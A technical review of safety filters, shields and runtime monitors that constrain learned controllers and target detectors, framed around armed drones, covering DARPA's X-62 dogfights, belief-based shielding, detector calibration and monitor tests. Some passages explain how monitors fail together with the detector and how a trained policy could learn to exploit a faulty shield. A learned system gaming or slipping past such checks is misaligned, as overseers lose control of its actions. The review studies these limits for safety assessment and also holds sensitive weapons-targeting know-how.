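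The design has three layers of protection. The first is a barrier-function filter, which changes the network's command only as much as needed to make it safe. The second is a monitor already built into the test aircraft, which turns off the experimental software if the aircraft exceeds limits on quantities such as airspeed, bank angle or load. The third is a safety pilot, who can take over at any time. If the filter develops a fault and cannot produce a safe command, a selector switches control to the pilot. An uncrewed weapon has no pilot, so its designers would need another fallback for such a fault.

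Many of the resulting requirements concern the layer's inputs. Hobbs and colleagues list loss of satellite navigation among the conditions that could lead to a collision or to the aircraft leaving its permitted airspace. The filter also depends on the leader's reports of its position, so they require both aircraft to check those reports for implausible values. They assume no interference, because the test would take place in daylight and clear weather, without an adversary.

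An engineer may need to enter a new boundary during the flight, when the aircraft might already be too close to it to turn in time. The theorem doesn't cover an aircraft that starts outside the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the software to check the new boundary before passing it to the layer, and to alert the pilot if the aircraft cannot respect it. They also assume that people will change the boundary only while the safety pilot is flying. An armed drone would face the same problem if a commander moved its permitted area during a mission.

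### Learned agents in DARPA's dogfights

Learned agents have flown the X-62, a modified F-16, under hand-written limits in the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), developers first loaded their agents into the aircraft in early December 2022. The team had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when an agent fought mock dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If this was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart.

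The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes "safety trips" around the agents, including code that defined the permitted flight envelope, helped prevent collisions and restricted weapons use. Safety pilots were also on board, and Kohler writes that they never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. An official in DARPA's video said there were no violations of the training rules, which set safety and ethical norms for air combat practice.

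These results are encouraging, but they do not isolate the effect of the rule layer. Kohler's statement covers only the pilots' own switch, not the automatic trips, and none of these accounts gives the number of times a trip intervened. The flights are strong evidence that the layer works if the trips often blocked dangerous commands, but if the trips never intervened, the agents complied because of their training and the flights did not test the layer. Training probably played some part, since The Washington Times (2024) reports that an earlier agent, which beat a human pilot 5–0 in a simulator, had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe.

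Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that officials declined to say who won the September dogfights, citing national security. The programme manager said there were still gaps between simulation and flight. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said the agents sometimes behaved in ways the team did not expect. He defined trust as achieving the aims of a dogfight while complying with the norms.

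The flights lend some support to Wan and colleagues' argument that developers can replace the model behind a rule layer. The War Zone reports that the team reprogrammed the agents almost daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of code. Valpiani told Defense One that the crew could switch between versions of an agent in the air. Another official said the aircraft's safety features let the team take greater technical risks. Valpiani also said that no civil or military route yet existed for certifying learned agents in flight-critical systems. The safety features therefore made the tests possible but did not settle whether such an agent could enter service.

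### Measured rules in the air

The Guardrails flights give good reason to expect that a rule layer can keep an aircraft within an area and an altitude range, even when the commands it receives would take it outside them, provided that its instruments are accurate and it can fly the backup manoeuvre. On the hypothetical drone with the rocket-launcher task, the permitted-area rule should be easier to enforce, because the interlock can hold fire, whereas Guardrails had to turn a fast jet in time. The flights do not establish how often a rule layer would fail, especially with a learned controller that has trained against it.

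The evidence is weaker for rules about distance from other objects, because those rules depend on measuring where the objects are. Air Force test pilot Gregory Search explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the X-62 did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative adversaries. The opposing aircraft supplied its own position and movement in fewer than 100 numbers, so the X-62's agents did not have to detect it. An operational aircraft may have to process megabits of sensor data per second.

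According to DARPA's *ACE* page, the demonstrations continued in 2024. Search names two programmes that should introduce the missing difficulties. DARPA's AI Reinforcements programme plans to test several agents that have only partial information about their surroundings, and the Air Force's VENOM programme plans to build the agent's picture of the world from the sensors of operational F-16s. An enemy vehicle will not broadcast its position, so a weapon that must keep 500 metres from one has to find it first, perhaps with a learned detector.

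## Simulations in which the rule layer relies on learned perception

In the X-62 dogfights, the opposing aircraft supplied its own position, and the proofs assumed that a shield's readings are correct. A weapon that has to find its own target usually uses a neural network to estimate the target's state from camera images. Researchers have studied shields that depend on such estimates mostly in simulation, where the true state is known and every error can be detected.

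A shield with access to the true state can forbid an action outright, but one that relies on a network's estimate can only forbid actions whose probability of being wrong exceeds some limit. Someone has to set that limit. For example, "never fire at a lorry" becomes "fire only if the object is a launcher with at least 95 percent probability". *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) works out how to enforce such a limit. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of a system whose state the controller cannot observe directly.

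### From error rates to a range of beliefs

The method starts from a shield that assumes perfect perception and lists the acceptable actions in every true state. The remaining steps deal with uncertainty about which state the system is in.

Engineers first run the network on images whose correct labels they know, and count its outputs. Suppose a detector labels 10 out of 100 lorries as launchers. The best estimate of this error rate is 10 percent, but the Clopper–Pearson formula, a standard method for such counts, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4.9 to 17.6 percent. With 100 errors in 1,000 images, the interval narrows to roughly 8.2 to 12.0 percent.

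Scarbro and Mangal calculate a confidence interval for the rate of each pairing of a true state with a possible output. All the intervals have to be right at once, so each has to be wider than it would be alone. Their aircraft-taxiing task has 16 states and 16 outputs, so there are 256 rates. For 95 percent confidence in all the intervals together, with the risk split equally, each can have only about a 0.02 percent chance of missing the true rate.

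During a run, the software maintains a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. After every action, it updates the belief to reflect where the system has probably moved. It then raises the probability of states that often produce the network's latest output and lowers the others. Because the rates are intervals, many beliefs fit the same history, and the software has to track the whole range. The exact range quickly becomes too complicated to compute, so the software uses a slightly larger one that contains it. This can make the shield stricter, but never more permissive.

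The shield evaluates each action under the belief in this range that is least favourable to that action. It allows the action only if the probability that it is acceptable is still at least β, a threshold that people set in advance.

Scarbro and Mangal illustrate this with two abstract states, which could be a launcher and a lorry. Before the next image arrives, the probability that the object is a launcher lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then outputs "launcher". According to the labelled data, it does so for 70 to 90 percent of launchers and for 20 to 40 percent of lorries. The lowest belief consistent with all this combines the lowest starting probability, the lowest rate for launchers and the highest rate for lorries:

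(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28 / 0.52 = 7/13, or about 0.54

The highest probability is about 0.87. If firing is acceptable only at a launcher, the shield blocks it at a threshold of 0.6 but would allow it at 0.5. A simpler shield that used the midpoint of each range would calculate about 0.73 and allow firing at 0.6.

In the same example, a second "launcher" output raises the lowest belief to 0.67, and six in a row raise it to 0.95. The calculation treats every output as independent evidence, because in this kind of model the chance of an error depends only on the current state. But if the network mistakes a lorry under a tarpaulin for a launcher in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. A camera taking 30 images a second would supply the six outputs in a fifth of a second, and a shield with a threshold of 0.95 would then allow the shot. Assuming independence is less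 harmful on a taxiway, where the aircraft's position and the view keep changing.

### A guarantee that shrinks with every step

Scarbro and Mangal prove a lower limit on the chance that the system stays safe for H steps:

probability of staying safe ≥ (βγ)^H

At each step, the admitted action is acceptable with probability at least β. An acceptable action keeps the system in the safe set with probability at least γ, which allows for randomness in the system's movements. Multiplying these bounds over H steps gives the formula, which holds only if the true error rates lie inside the intervals.

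With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, the guaranteed probability of safety over 20 steps is 0.95^20, or 0.358, so the guarantee allows up to 64 percent of runs to fail. Guaranteeing 99 percent safety over 20 steps would require a threshold of about 0.9995.

The taxiing simulations avoided failure more often than the guarantee required. At β = 0.95, 66 percent of runs avoided failure, against a guaranteed 35.8 percent. At β = 0.90, 74.5 percent did, against a guaranteed 12.2 percent. The stricter threshold had the better guarantee but more measured failures, though with 200 runs at each setting, the difference in failures could be chance. The formula behind the guarantee doesn't predict how often a system will fail. Scarbro and Mangal describe it as a lower bound that can become vacuous over long runs.

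Long runs are less of a problem for a target-type rule than for steering, because the rule applies only at the moment of release, not throughout the flight. For a single release, H is 1 and the guarantee is 0.95. But over 20 releases, the guaranteed chance that all of them hit permitted targets falls to 35.8 percent.

### Failing and getting stuck

Scarbro and Mangal tested five shields in the taxiing task, where a simulated aircraft uses a camera to follow a line along the taxiway. A run fails if the aircraft strays too far from the line or turns too far away from it within 20 steps. The error rates came from a real taxiing network. The stuck rate is the share of runs that end because the shield blocks every available action.

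A neural network that had been trained without a shield proposed the actions. When the shield blocked a proposal, the software picked a permitted action at random. The table shows each shield's results at the setting where it failed least often.

| Shield | What it tracks | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval (β = 0.90) | The full range of beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
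| Sampling (β = 0.95) | 500 sample beliefs from the range | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% |
| Single-belief (β = 0.95) | One best-estimate belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Possibility-based | Which states are possible, without probabilities | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| Memoryless (β = 0.95) | Only the latest output | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |

The memoryless shield had the fewest failures of the five because it stopped nearly every run, and all 17 runs it did not stop failed. With the interval shield, about a third of the runs that did not get stuck failed. The failure rate among runs that continue matters for a weapon, because a shield that holds fire nine times out of ten is little reassurance if the remaining shots go wrong.

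The strongest shield still failed in a quarter of the runs. Scarbro and Mangal attribute this to the difficulty of the task, in which several positions remain plausible after the network has read an image. In their words, the shield "cannot recover information that the sensor channel never supplied". They compared the shields only with each other, not with an unshielded controller, so the results don't measure how much any shield helped.

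The interval shield's lead is also smaller than it appears in the table. When Scarbro and Mangal set the single-belief shield to maximise safe runs, it finished 63 percent of runs safely, failed in 36 percent and got stuck in 1 percent. In a further test, they varied the width of the intervals and chose the error rates within them that made the shields fail as often as possible. At the best settings, the interval shield failed in 27 percent of runs, compared with 29.5 percent for the single-belief shield, but got stuck in 19.5 percent, compared with 0.5 percent.

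Results on the other three tasks depended mainly on how much each output revealed about the state:

- In the pole-balancing task, a cart has to keep a pole upright. The network has 82 possible outputs for 82 states, and each output nearly identifies the state. All the shields that could run on this task finished 97 to 99 percent of runs safely at their best settings, and none got stuck.
- In the obstacle task, a robot crosses a grid of 50 states, but there are only three different outputs. The interval shield failed in 5.5 percent of runs and got stuck in 80.5 percent.
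- In the refuelling task, the outputs no longer reveal whether the vehicle has crashed or has any fuel left. Shields set to avoid every failure got stuck in 84 to 100 percent of runs. The memoryless shield at a lenient threshold finished 97 percent safely and failed in 3 percent.

The interval shield was also too slow to use on the pole-balancing and refuelling tasks. On the taxiing task, it took 83 milliseconds per decision, about 9,000 times as long as the single-belief shield.

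### Prediction sets and corrected readings

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier design that does not use beliefs. Its network outputs a set of possible states instead of one. The design builds this set with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a cutoff using labelled images left out of training. In its common form, engineers look at the score the network gave the correct answer for each image and choose a cutoff that, say, 95 percent of these scores exceed. The set then contains every state that scores above the cutoff. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set.

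The set contains the true state 95 percent of the time only if the new images are statistically similar to the calibration images, a condition called exchangeability. A shield undermines this condition because it changes the controller's actions and therefore which images the camera takes. Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their calibration images came from a robot placed at random on a simulated taxiway, so they do not claim to have established the safety guarantee they wanted. They leave the remedy, recalibrating repeatedly with the shield running, to future work.

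They tested the design with 5,500 simulated images and 15 states. Demanding higher coverage made the sets larger, which reduced failures and increased the chance of getting stuck. Scarbro and Mangal later ran the same shield next to theirs on these data:

| Shield and setting | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5 percent coverage | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal, 95 percent coverage | 75% | 0% | 25% |
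| Interval, β = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single-belief, β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

The 95 percent coverage applies to one image at a time. If the misses were independent, the true state would fall outside the set at least once in 64 percent of 20-step runs. A commander who sees "95 percent" on a configuration screen would need to know whether the figure applies to each image, each strike or the whole mission.

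*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) describes a method that changes the perception estimate instead of blocking the action. The simulated car uses two neural networks to estimate its position in the lane and its distance from the car in front. Another network, trained on 5,000 pairs of estimates and true values, turns each estimate into a set of states that could have produced it. The software then passes the riskiest state in the set to the controller. If the estimated gap is 30 metres but gaps of 22 to 35 metres could produce that estimate, the car drives as if the gap were 22 metres.

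Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe if the true state is always in the set, the controller is safe when it has correct readings, and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. They tested the method in 54 scenarios, combining three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With correct readings, the car finished all 54 safely. With the networks' uncorrected estimates, it finished 9 safely, all in clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 runs safe, or 73 percent, and those 33 took only 2.8 percent longer on average than runs with correct readings.

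In the 12 scenarios that the method could not rescue, the set sometimes left out the true state. On separate test data, it contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time. The proof is sound, but its main assumption concerns a learned model, which was wrong in the other 8.8 percent of cases.

The 12 losses were also uneven across the three controllers. The method had 15 unsafe scenarios to rescue with each controller, and it lost nine with one, three with another and none with the third. This is a reason to be cautious about swapping the model behind a gate, as Wan and colleagues propose, when the gate's inputs come from a camera. Each controller steers the car into different situations, and the perception networks may be worse in some of them.

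For a targeting system, the riskiest state is usually that the object is protected, so the correction amounts to holding fire whenever a lorry is in the set. This assumption fails for a ship's gun defending against missiles. No single reading of an unclear object is cautious there, because treating it as an airliner and treating it as a missile are both dangerous.

### Removing the shield after training

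If training under a shield taught a model the rule, the model might still follow it when the shield's perception failed. In an older experiment, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*) trained agents with a shield and then took it away. The agents did six tasks in small simulated grids, such as reaching an exit while avoiding a faster robot. The shield, the possibility-based one in the table of taxiing results, tracks which states are possible but not how likely each one is. It needs a correct map of which states can follow which.

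The rule violation count for one learning algorithm covers 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode, and is averaged over the six tasks.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The agents that suddenly lost their shield broke the rule about half as often as agents that never had one. They had learned some good routes under the shield, but they had never entered a forbidden state or received the penalty for it, so they had not learned to avoid such states. During the gradual fade, the probability that the shield applied fell from 1 to 0. The agents then received occasional penalties and learned from them while the shield still prevented most violations. Five violations remained, so even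 this training did not guarantee that the agents followed the rule.

The same shield allowed no violations in the grids of Carr and colleagues, where its map was correct, but with noisy perception in the taxiing task it got stuck in 91 percent of runs and failed in the other 9 percent.

Newer work mostly agrees that the safety filter has to stay on. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) explains that the safety guarantee covers only the filtered action, not the policy on its own. In certain settings, an unsafe policy also forces the filter to intervene so often that the system drifts far from its intended behaviour. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), real robots completed about 80 percent of their tasks with or without a safety filter, so their success rate did not indicate whether they obeyed the safety limit. They had no violations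 with the filter, but without it they broke the limit in every run and were in an unsafe state 56 percent of the time.

Training can still teach a policy to work well with its filter. The robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) experience the filter's corrections during training and learn tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections. The filter stays on in deployment. It is partly learned, with a trained network judging which actions are safe, so it isn't a hand-written rule layer.

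*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves a stronger result under strict conditions. The filter must prevent every violation while blocking as little as possible. A policy trained with such a filter eventually performs as well as the best policy that obeys the rule, as long as the filter stays on. No shield in the taxiing task came close to meeting these conditions.

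Training with a faulty shield could teach a policy to exploit the shield's errors. Suppose a detector tends to label flatbed lorries as launchers when it views them from the north, and training rewards every strike that the shield admits. The policy then earns more reward by approaching from the north, and learns to do so without representing lorries or rules. Scarbro and Mangal trained their controller without a shield and penalised it for real failures, so their experiments don't test for this. Developers of a targeting model could do the same in a simulator that records what each object is, but the penalties would cover only the mistakes that the simulated detector makes.

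### From taxiways to targets

The difference between the pole-balancing and obstacle tasks is probably the most useful result for targeting. Satellite navigation nearly pinpoints an aircraft's position, much as each output in the pole-balancing task nearly identifies the state. A shield that keeps the weapon within the permitted area can therefore be strict and still leave the weapon usable. A camera image of a truck under a net may fit several kinds of object. This is closer to the taxiing or obstacle tasks, where no threshold removed both failures and stuck runs.

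A stuck run counts against a shield in these benchmarks. A weapon can usually hold fire, though, so a commander can accept a threshold so high that it would make a taxiing aircraft useless. Missed targets will create pressure to lower it because people notice them at once, while a wrong identification may come to light much later or not at all.

Other features of the benchmarks favor the method. Scarbro and Mangal assume that the system's movements are known exactly, and their largest task has 344 states. Two of their four tasks use invented error rates. Measuring a real detector's error rates requires labelled images of every relevant object, and images of enemy equipment may be scarce. If a network correctly labels all 20 available images of a launcher, the 95 percent confidence interval for its miss rate still extends to 17 percent.

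Someone also has to supply the shield's starting belief. In the two-state example, the probability of a launcher began at 0.4 to 0.6, which might suit a valley where intelligence has just reported one. If only one truck in a hundred is a launcher, the shield needs 14 consecutive "launcher" outputs instead of six to reach 0.95. If the starting probability is too high, the shield allows shots it should block, and its log still records the threshold as met.

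The greatest difference between the simulations and real use is the opponent. In the harshest simulations, the error rates were as bad as the intervals allowed but stayed within them. An enemy who parks launchers beside lorries, paints decoys or covers everything with the same netting can push the error rates outside anything in the labelled data. Scarbro and Mangal's guarantee then no longer holds, and the operator couldn't tell from the calculation, so detecting the change would take a separate monitor.

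## Image tests of class filters and detector monitors

The shields in the taxiing simulations relied on error rates that engineers had measured beforehand. Tests on images show how much such rates shift when the vehicles, terrain or sensor change. These tests are most directly relevant to the class filter, the simplest rule layer for a detector.

A detector typically proposes many boxes for each image, most of them with low scores. Software merges the boxes that overlap on the same object, and the class filter discards those with the wrong label or too low a score. Raising the threshold removes more false detections, but it also removes real targets with low scores. According to *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), evaluations commonly fix the threshold at a value such as 0.3 or 0.5. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine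 Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied a network that finds runways in images taken during landing, and chose a threshold of 0.695 as a compromise between finding runways and avoiding false detections. Neither approach limits the share of wrong detections among those that pass the filter when the detector is used somewhere else.

### What a confidence of 0.90 means

A detector is calibrated when its scores match how often it is right. In the example from *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80 percent of the time. Ordinary training does not ensure this, because it can lower the measured error by pushing the final totals for each label further apart, even when the detector already labels every training image correctly. Suppose the totals for "launcher" and "lorry" are 2 and 0, which gives the launcher label a score of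 0.88. If training moves them to 4 and 0, the score rises to 0.98, but the detector may be no better at telling launchers from lorries.

Engineers can correct the scores with labelled images left out of training. In temperature scaling, a common method, they divide the totals by one number, chosen so that the scores fit the observed results. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) applies a similar correction to a network that judged whether an image contained a vehicle. The original scores were too close to 0 and 1, and the correction moved them towards the middle.

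Such a correction is reliable only in conditions like those of the labelled images. As *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, weather lasts for minutes and may be rare in the images used for calibration. Suppose 5 percent of the labelled images show fog, and the detector is wrong on 20 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. Its average error rate is about 2 percent, but on a mission flown entirely in fog it is 20 percent.

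*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that objects the detector misses have no score. Detectors also don't output the probability that a region is empty, so engineers have no such probability to recalibrate, according to *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025). An empty list of detections therefore satisfies any rule that forbids firing near people, whether nobody is there or the detector has missed someone.

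### A thousand vehicles in one valley

A class filter can pass mostly wrong targets when the permitted type is rare, even if its detector has low error rates. Suppose a permitted area contains 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are rocket launchers. The detector finds 90 percent of the launchers and labels 2 percent of the other vehicles as launchers. The filter then passes 18 launchers and about 20 other vehicles.

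| Situation | Launchers passed | Other vehicles passed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 18 of 20 | 20 of 980 | 52% |
| Higher threshold | 12 of 20 | 2 of 980 | 14% |
| Higher threshold, after a shift | 12 of 20 | 20 of 980 | 62% |
| Higher threshold, after a shift, in an area with few other vehicles | 12 of 20 | 1 of 50 | 8% |

Every detection in the table conforms to the configuration, including the wrong ones.

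Raising the threshold helps a great deal as long as the error rates stay where the engineers measured them. In the second row, the detector finds 60 percent of the launchers and mislabels 0.2 percent of the other vehicles. If new terrain or camouflage pushes the mislabelling rate back up to 2 percent, the commander has lost a third of the correct detections, and a larger share of all detections is wrong than before the change. Choosing an area with only 50 other vehicles, which is a measured rule, protects much better against such a rise.

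The mix of vehicles can also change while the detector performs the same on each type. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls this a label shift. At the higher threshold, a test set of 500 launchers and 500 other vehicles would give 300 correct detections and 1 wrong one, so 99.7 percent of detections would be right. In the valley, 86 percent are right.

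The same shift also makes the scores miscalibrated. If a score of 0.90 means nine launchers for every lorry in the balanced test set, it means nine launchers for every 49 other vehicles in the valley, where other vehicles outnumber launchers 49 to 1. The probability that the vehicle is a launcher is then about 16 percent. The commander would need a score of about 0.998 to be 90 percent sure. Engineers can correct the scores if they know the mix of vehicles, but a commander can only estimate it.

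As with the flight tests, it takes a long error-free record to support a low failure rate. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the mislabelling rate is no higher than 0.2 percent takes about 1,500 independent images of other vehicles without an error. After 300 images without an error, the rate could still be 1 percent, which in the valley would mean about 10 wrong detections alongside the 12 correct ones.

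### Recognition tests under changed conditions

Recent tests suggest that shifts large enough to matter are common. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. Its mean average precision, which combines how well a detector finds, labels and places objects across many thresholds, was 86.6 out of 100 on vehicles without camouflage and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Branches and netting lowered the score most. The photographs were mostly close-ups in which the vehicles remained clearly visible, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart, which a class filter relies on.

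Adding training images with computer-generated camouflage raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9 without a clear loss on the others. Training can therefore recover part of the drop when developers know what kind of camouflage to expect. The test set was small, with 303 camouflaged images of seven vehicle types.

Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested an off-the-shelf classifier on 289 vehicle images cut from three public videos from Ukraine. It correctly classified 81 percent of the images from one video and 88 percent from another, but only 45 percent from the third. They attribute the differences to video quality. A buyer who tested the classifier only on the first two videos would not have discovered its low accuracy on the third.

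Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, ran publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames of non-public military footage from France and Norway, some with snow, rain or trees in the way. The detectors had to find people and vehicles but not identify their types. The best reached an average precision of 29.3 percent, and on a stricter measure none exceeded 10 percent for small objects seen from the air. None had been trained on the military footage, and some scored lower because they left the gun barrel out of the box they drew around a tank. The test is good evidence that developers need military images, but we can infer little from it about how well a detector trained on them would perform.

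The model that scores best on familiar terrain may not be the best on new terrain. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a test of landmine detectors, the ranking changed on new terrain, and larger models did not consistently lose less performance. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes US Army researchers, lists road layouts, vehicle types, lighting and viewing angle among the causes of such losses in aerial images.

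### What a radar classifier learns from the ground

Some of these losses happen because the model learned to recognise something other than the vehicle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) studied networks that classify vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images. On a standard set of ten military vehicles, a network reached 99.1 percent accuracy. Shaya then blanked out the centre of every image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, and retrained and retested the network. It still identified the right vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing, because the ground in the training and test images contained clues to the vehicle type.

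A newer image set has 40 types of civilian vehicle in several scenes. A network trained on sandstone and bare soil scenes correctly classified 96.8 percent of held-out images from those scenes, but only 22.8 percent of images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. Giving it only the vehicle from each image raised this to 30.8 percent, so the unfamiliar ground had caused some of the errors. Another network, first trained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the ground even more and reached 16.8 percent on the new scenes.

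Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those in training. It averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees.

Shaya also tried a partly complete library, in which 30 vehicle types had training images at the test angle and 10 did not. At a 45-degree gap, the network recognised only 9.0 percent of images of the 10 missing types, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had images at that angle. It labelled 89.5 percent of them as one of the other 30 types. It had apparently learned to associate that angle with those 30 types.

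This could be a serious problem for a class filter, because armed forces have good reason to collect images of enemy launchers first. If the training images show launchers from steep angles but lorries only from shallow ones, a network might treat a steep view as evidence of a launcher. Extra images of the permitted target would then let more lorries pass the filter. Shaya describes such errors as confident but doesn't report confidence scores, so a high threshold might still stop some of them.

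### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by what they check, and built a simple one of each kind:

- A check on operating conditions compares the situation with limits that the designers set. In the runway study, it compared the aircraft's position and attitude with a normal approach path, using data that navigation sensors would supply in flight.
- A check on unfamiliar inputs compares each image with the training images. The study's version measured brightness, saturation, the variety of pixel values and the number of edges, and rejected images with extreme values.
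- A check on the model's own output looks for signs that the model has made a mistake. The study's version recorded the range of values in the detector's last layer during correct detections, and rejected detections outside it. A minimum confidence is also a check of this kind.

They tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images, each showing one runway that was not in the detector's training data. An image counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway, placed the box too inaccurately or marked a runway that wasn't there. The first two columns of figures below are shares of all images, and the last is calculated from their results.

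| Monitors | Wrong and accepted | Right but rejected | Wrong among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Input | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Output | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Conditions and input | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Conditions and output | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Input and output | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

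Any two monitors together cut the errors that got through from about 20 percent of all images to about 13 percent. Most of this reduction came from rejecting many images. All three monitors together rejected 48 percent of the wrong images but also 41 percent of all images, so they did only slightly better than rejecting images at random.

These monitors would roughly halve the number of wrong shots from a weapon that looks at each vehicle once and holds fire after a rejection. But the share of its shots that were wrong would fall only from 20 to 18 percent. If the weapon kept taking images until one passed, it could lose much of the reduction in wrong shots. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

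The study also had only one class, runways. A runway detector can miss or misplace a runway, but it doesn't have to distinguish a launcher from a lorry, so the figures don't show how well such monitors catch a wrong label.

### When the monitor fails on the same images

A monitor is most valuable on images on which the detector fails. Dario and colleagues tested this by corrupting the same 2,212 images with noise, blur, fog and excess brightness at three levels of severity. The table gives results for four of the 15 cases, as shares of all images.

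| Corruption | Detector wrong | Wrong, accepted by input check | Wrong, accepted by output check | Right, rejected by input check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 31.9% | 0% | 28.0% | 67.9% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 0% | 76.9% | 18.4% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 21.3% | 66.6% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 32.6% | 13.4% |

On the original images, the output check caught about a fifth of the detector's errors. Under heavy noise, the detector made four times as many errors, and the check caught only 6 percent of them. Dario and colleagues explain that such monitors use signals from the detector itself, so whatever disturbs the detector disturbs them too. This monitor also used only values attached to detected boxes, so it probably had little to examine when the detector found nothing.

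The input check, which does not use the detector's weights, rejected every image with heavy noise. With light noise, the detector was still right on 68 percent of images, but the check rejected almost all of them. With frosted blur, the detector was wrong on 38.6 percent of images, and the two monitors together accepted most of these, or 27.5 percent of all images. The conditions check could not have helped with any of these corruptions, because corrupting an image does not change the aircraft's position.

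Camouflage could cause the same kind of problem for a weapon. An image of a lorry under a net may have ordinary brightness, saturation and edges, so an input check like this one could accept the image while the detector mislabels the lorry.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tried a monitor that compares the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a separate network that learned general visual features without labels. They trained the monitor on images marked by whether the detector had missed anyone, so it learned to predict misses rather than how unfamiliar an image was.

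The detector found 64.3 percent of the people in ordinary photographs, and 84.5 percent of those in the images that the monitor accepted. The monitor's threshold was set to give false alarms on 5 percent of the images where the detector had missed nobody. Zimmermann and colleagues do not report the share of all images that the monitor rejected. Three standard checks for unfamiliar inputs, which used the detector's internal values, raised the share of people found from 64.3 percent to only about 65 percent. Most misses evidently happened in images that those checks did not flag as unusual.

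The improvement was much smaller on images from changed domains. For images with rain, snow or fog, the share of people found rose from 66.1 to 71.4 percent. Across weather and five kinds of unusual picture, such as cartoons and sketches, the average rose from 29.1 to 34.2 percent, so the detector still missed about two thirds of the people in the images the monitor accepted. The paper's conclusion gives 85 percent for both ordinary and novel images, which contradicts its own results. Zimmermann and colleagues also warn that an attacker could design images to fool both networks.

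Their results suggest that a second network helps, but that two networks working from the same image can still fail together. In the valley example, a monitor that catches nine out of ten mislabelled vehicles would miss 2 of the 20 that pass the lower threshold. A monitor that does as badly as the output check did under heavy noise would miss 19.

### Independent measurements and a second sensor

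A measured rule can avoid shared failures by limiting when the system may rely on a label rule. Shaya proposes one for radar, where the system normally knows its viewing angle. Software can compare that angle with those in the training library for each candidate vehicle type and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large.

The check has to cover every type that might be in the area. When Shaya's network mislabelled a type that had no images at a given angle, it usually chose one that did, so checking only the chosen label would have missed the gap. The rule also does not detect changes in terrain, which caused an equally large loss of accuracy.

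A second sensor can provide evidence about the object itself. Suppose a radar in the valley has the same error rates as the camera at its lower threshold, finding 90 percent of launchers and mislabelling 2 percent of other vehicles as launchers, and the filter requires both sensors to agree. If their errors are independent, the filter passes on average about 16 launchers and less than one other vehicle. About 2 percent of the passed detections are wrong, compared with 52 percent for the camera alone.

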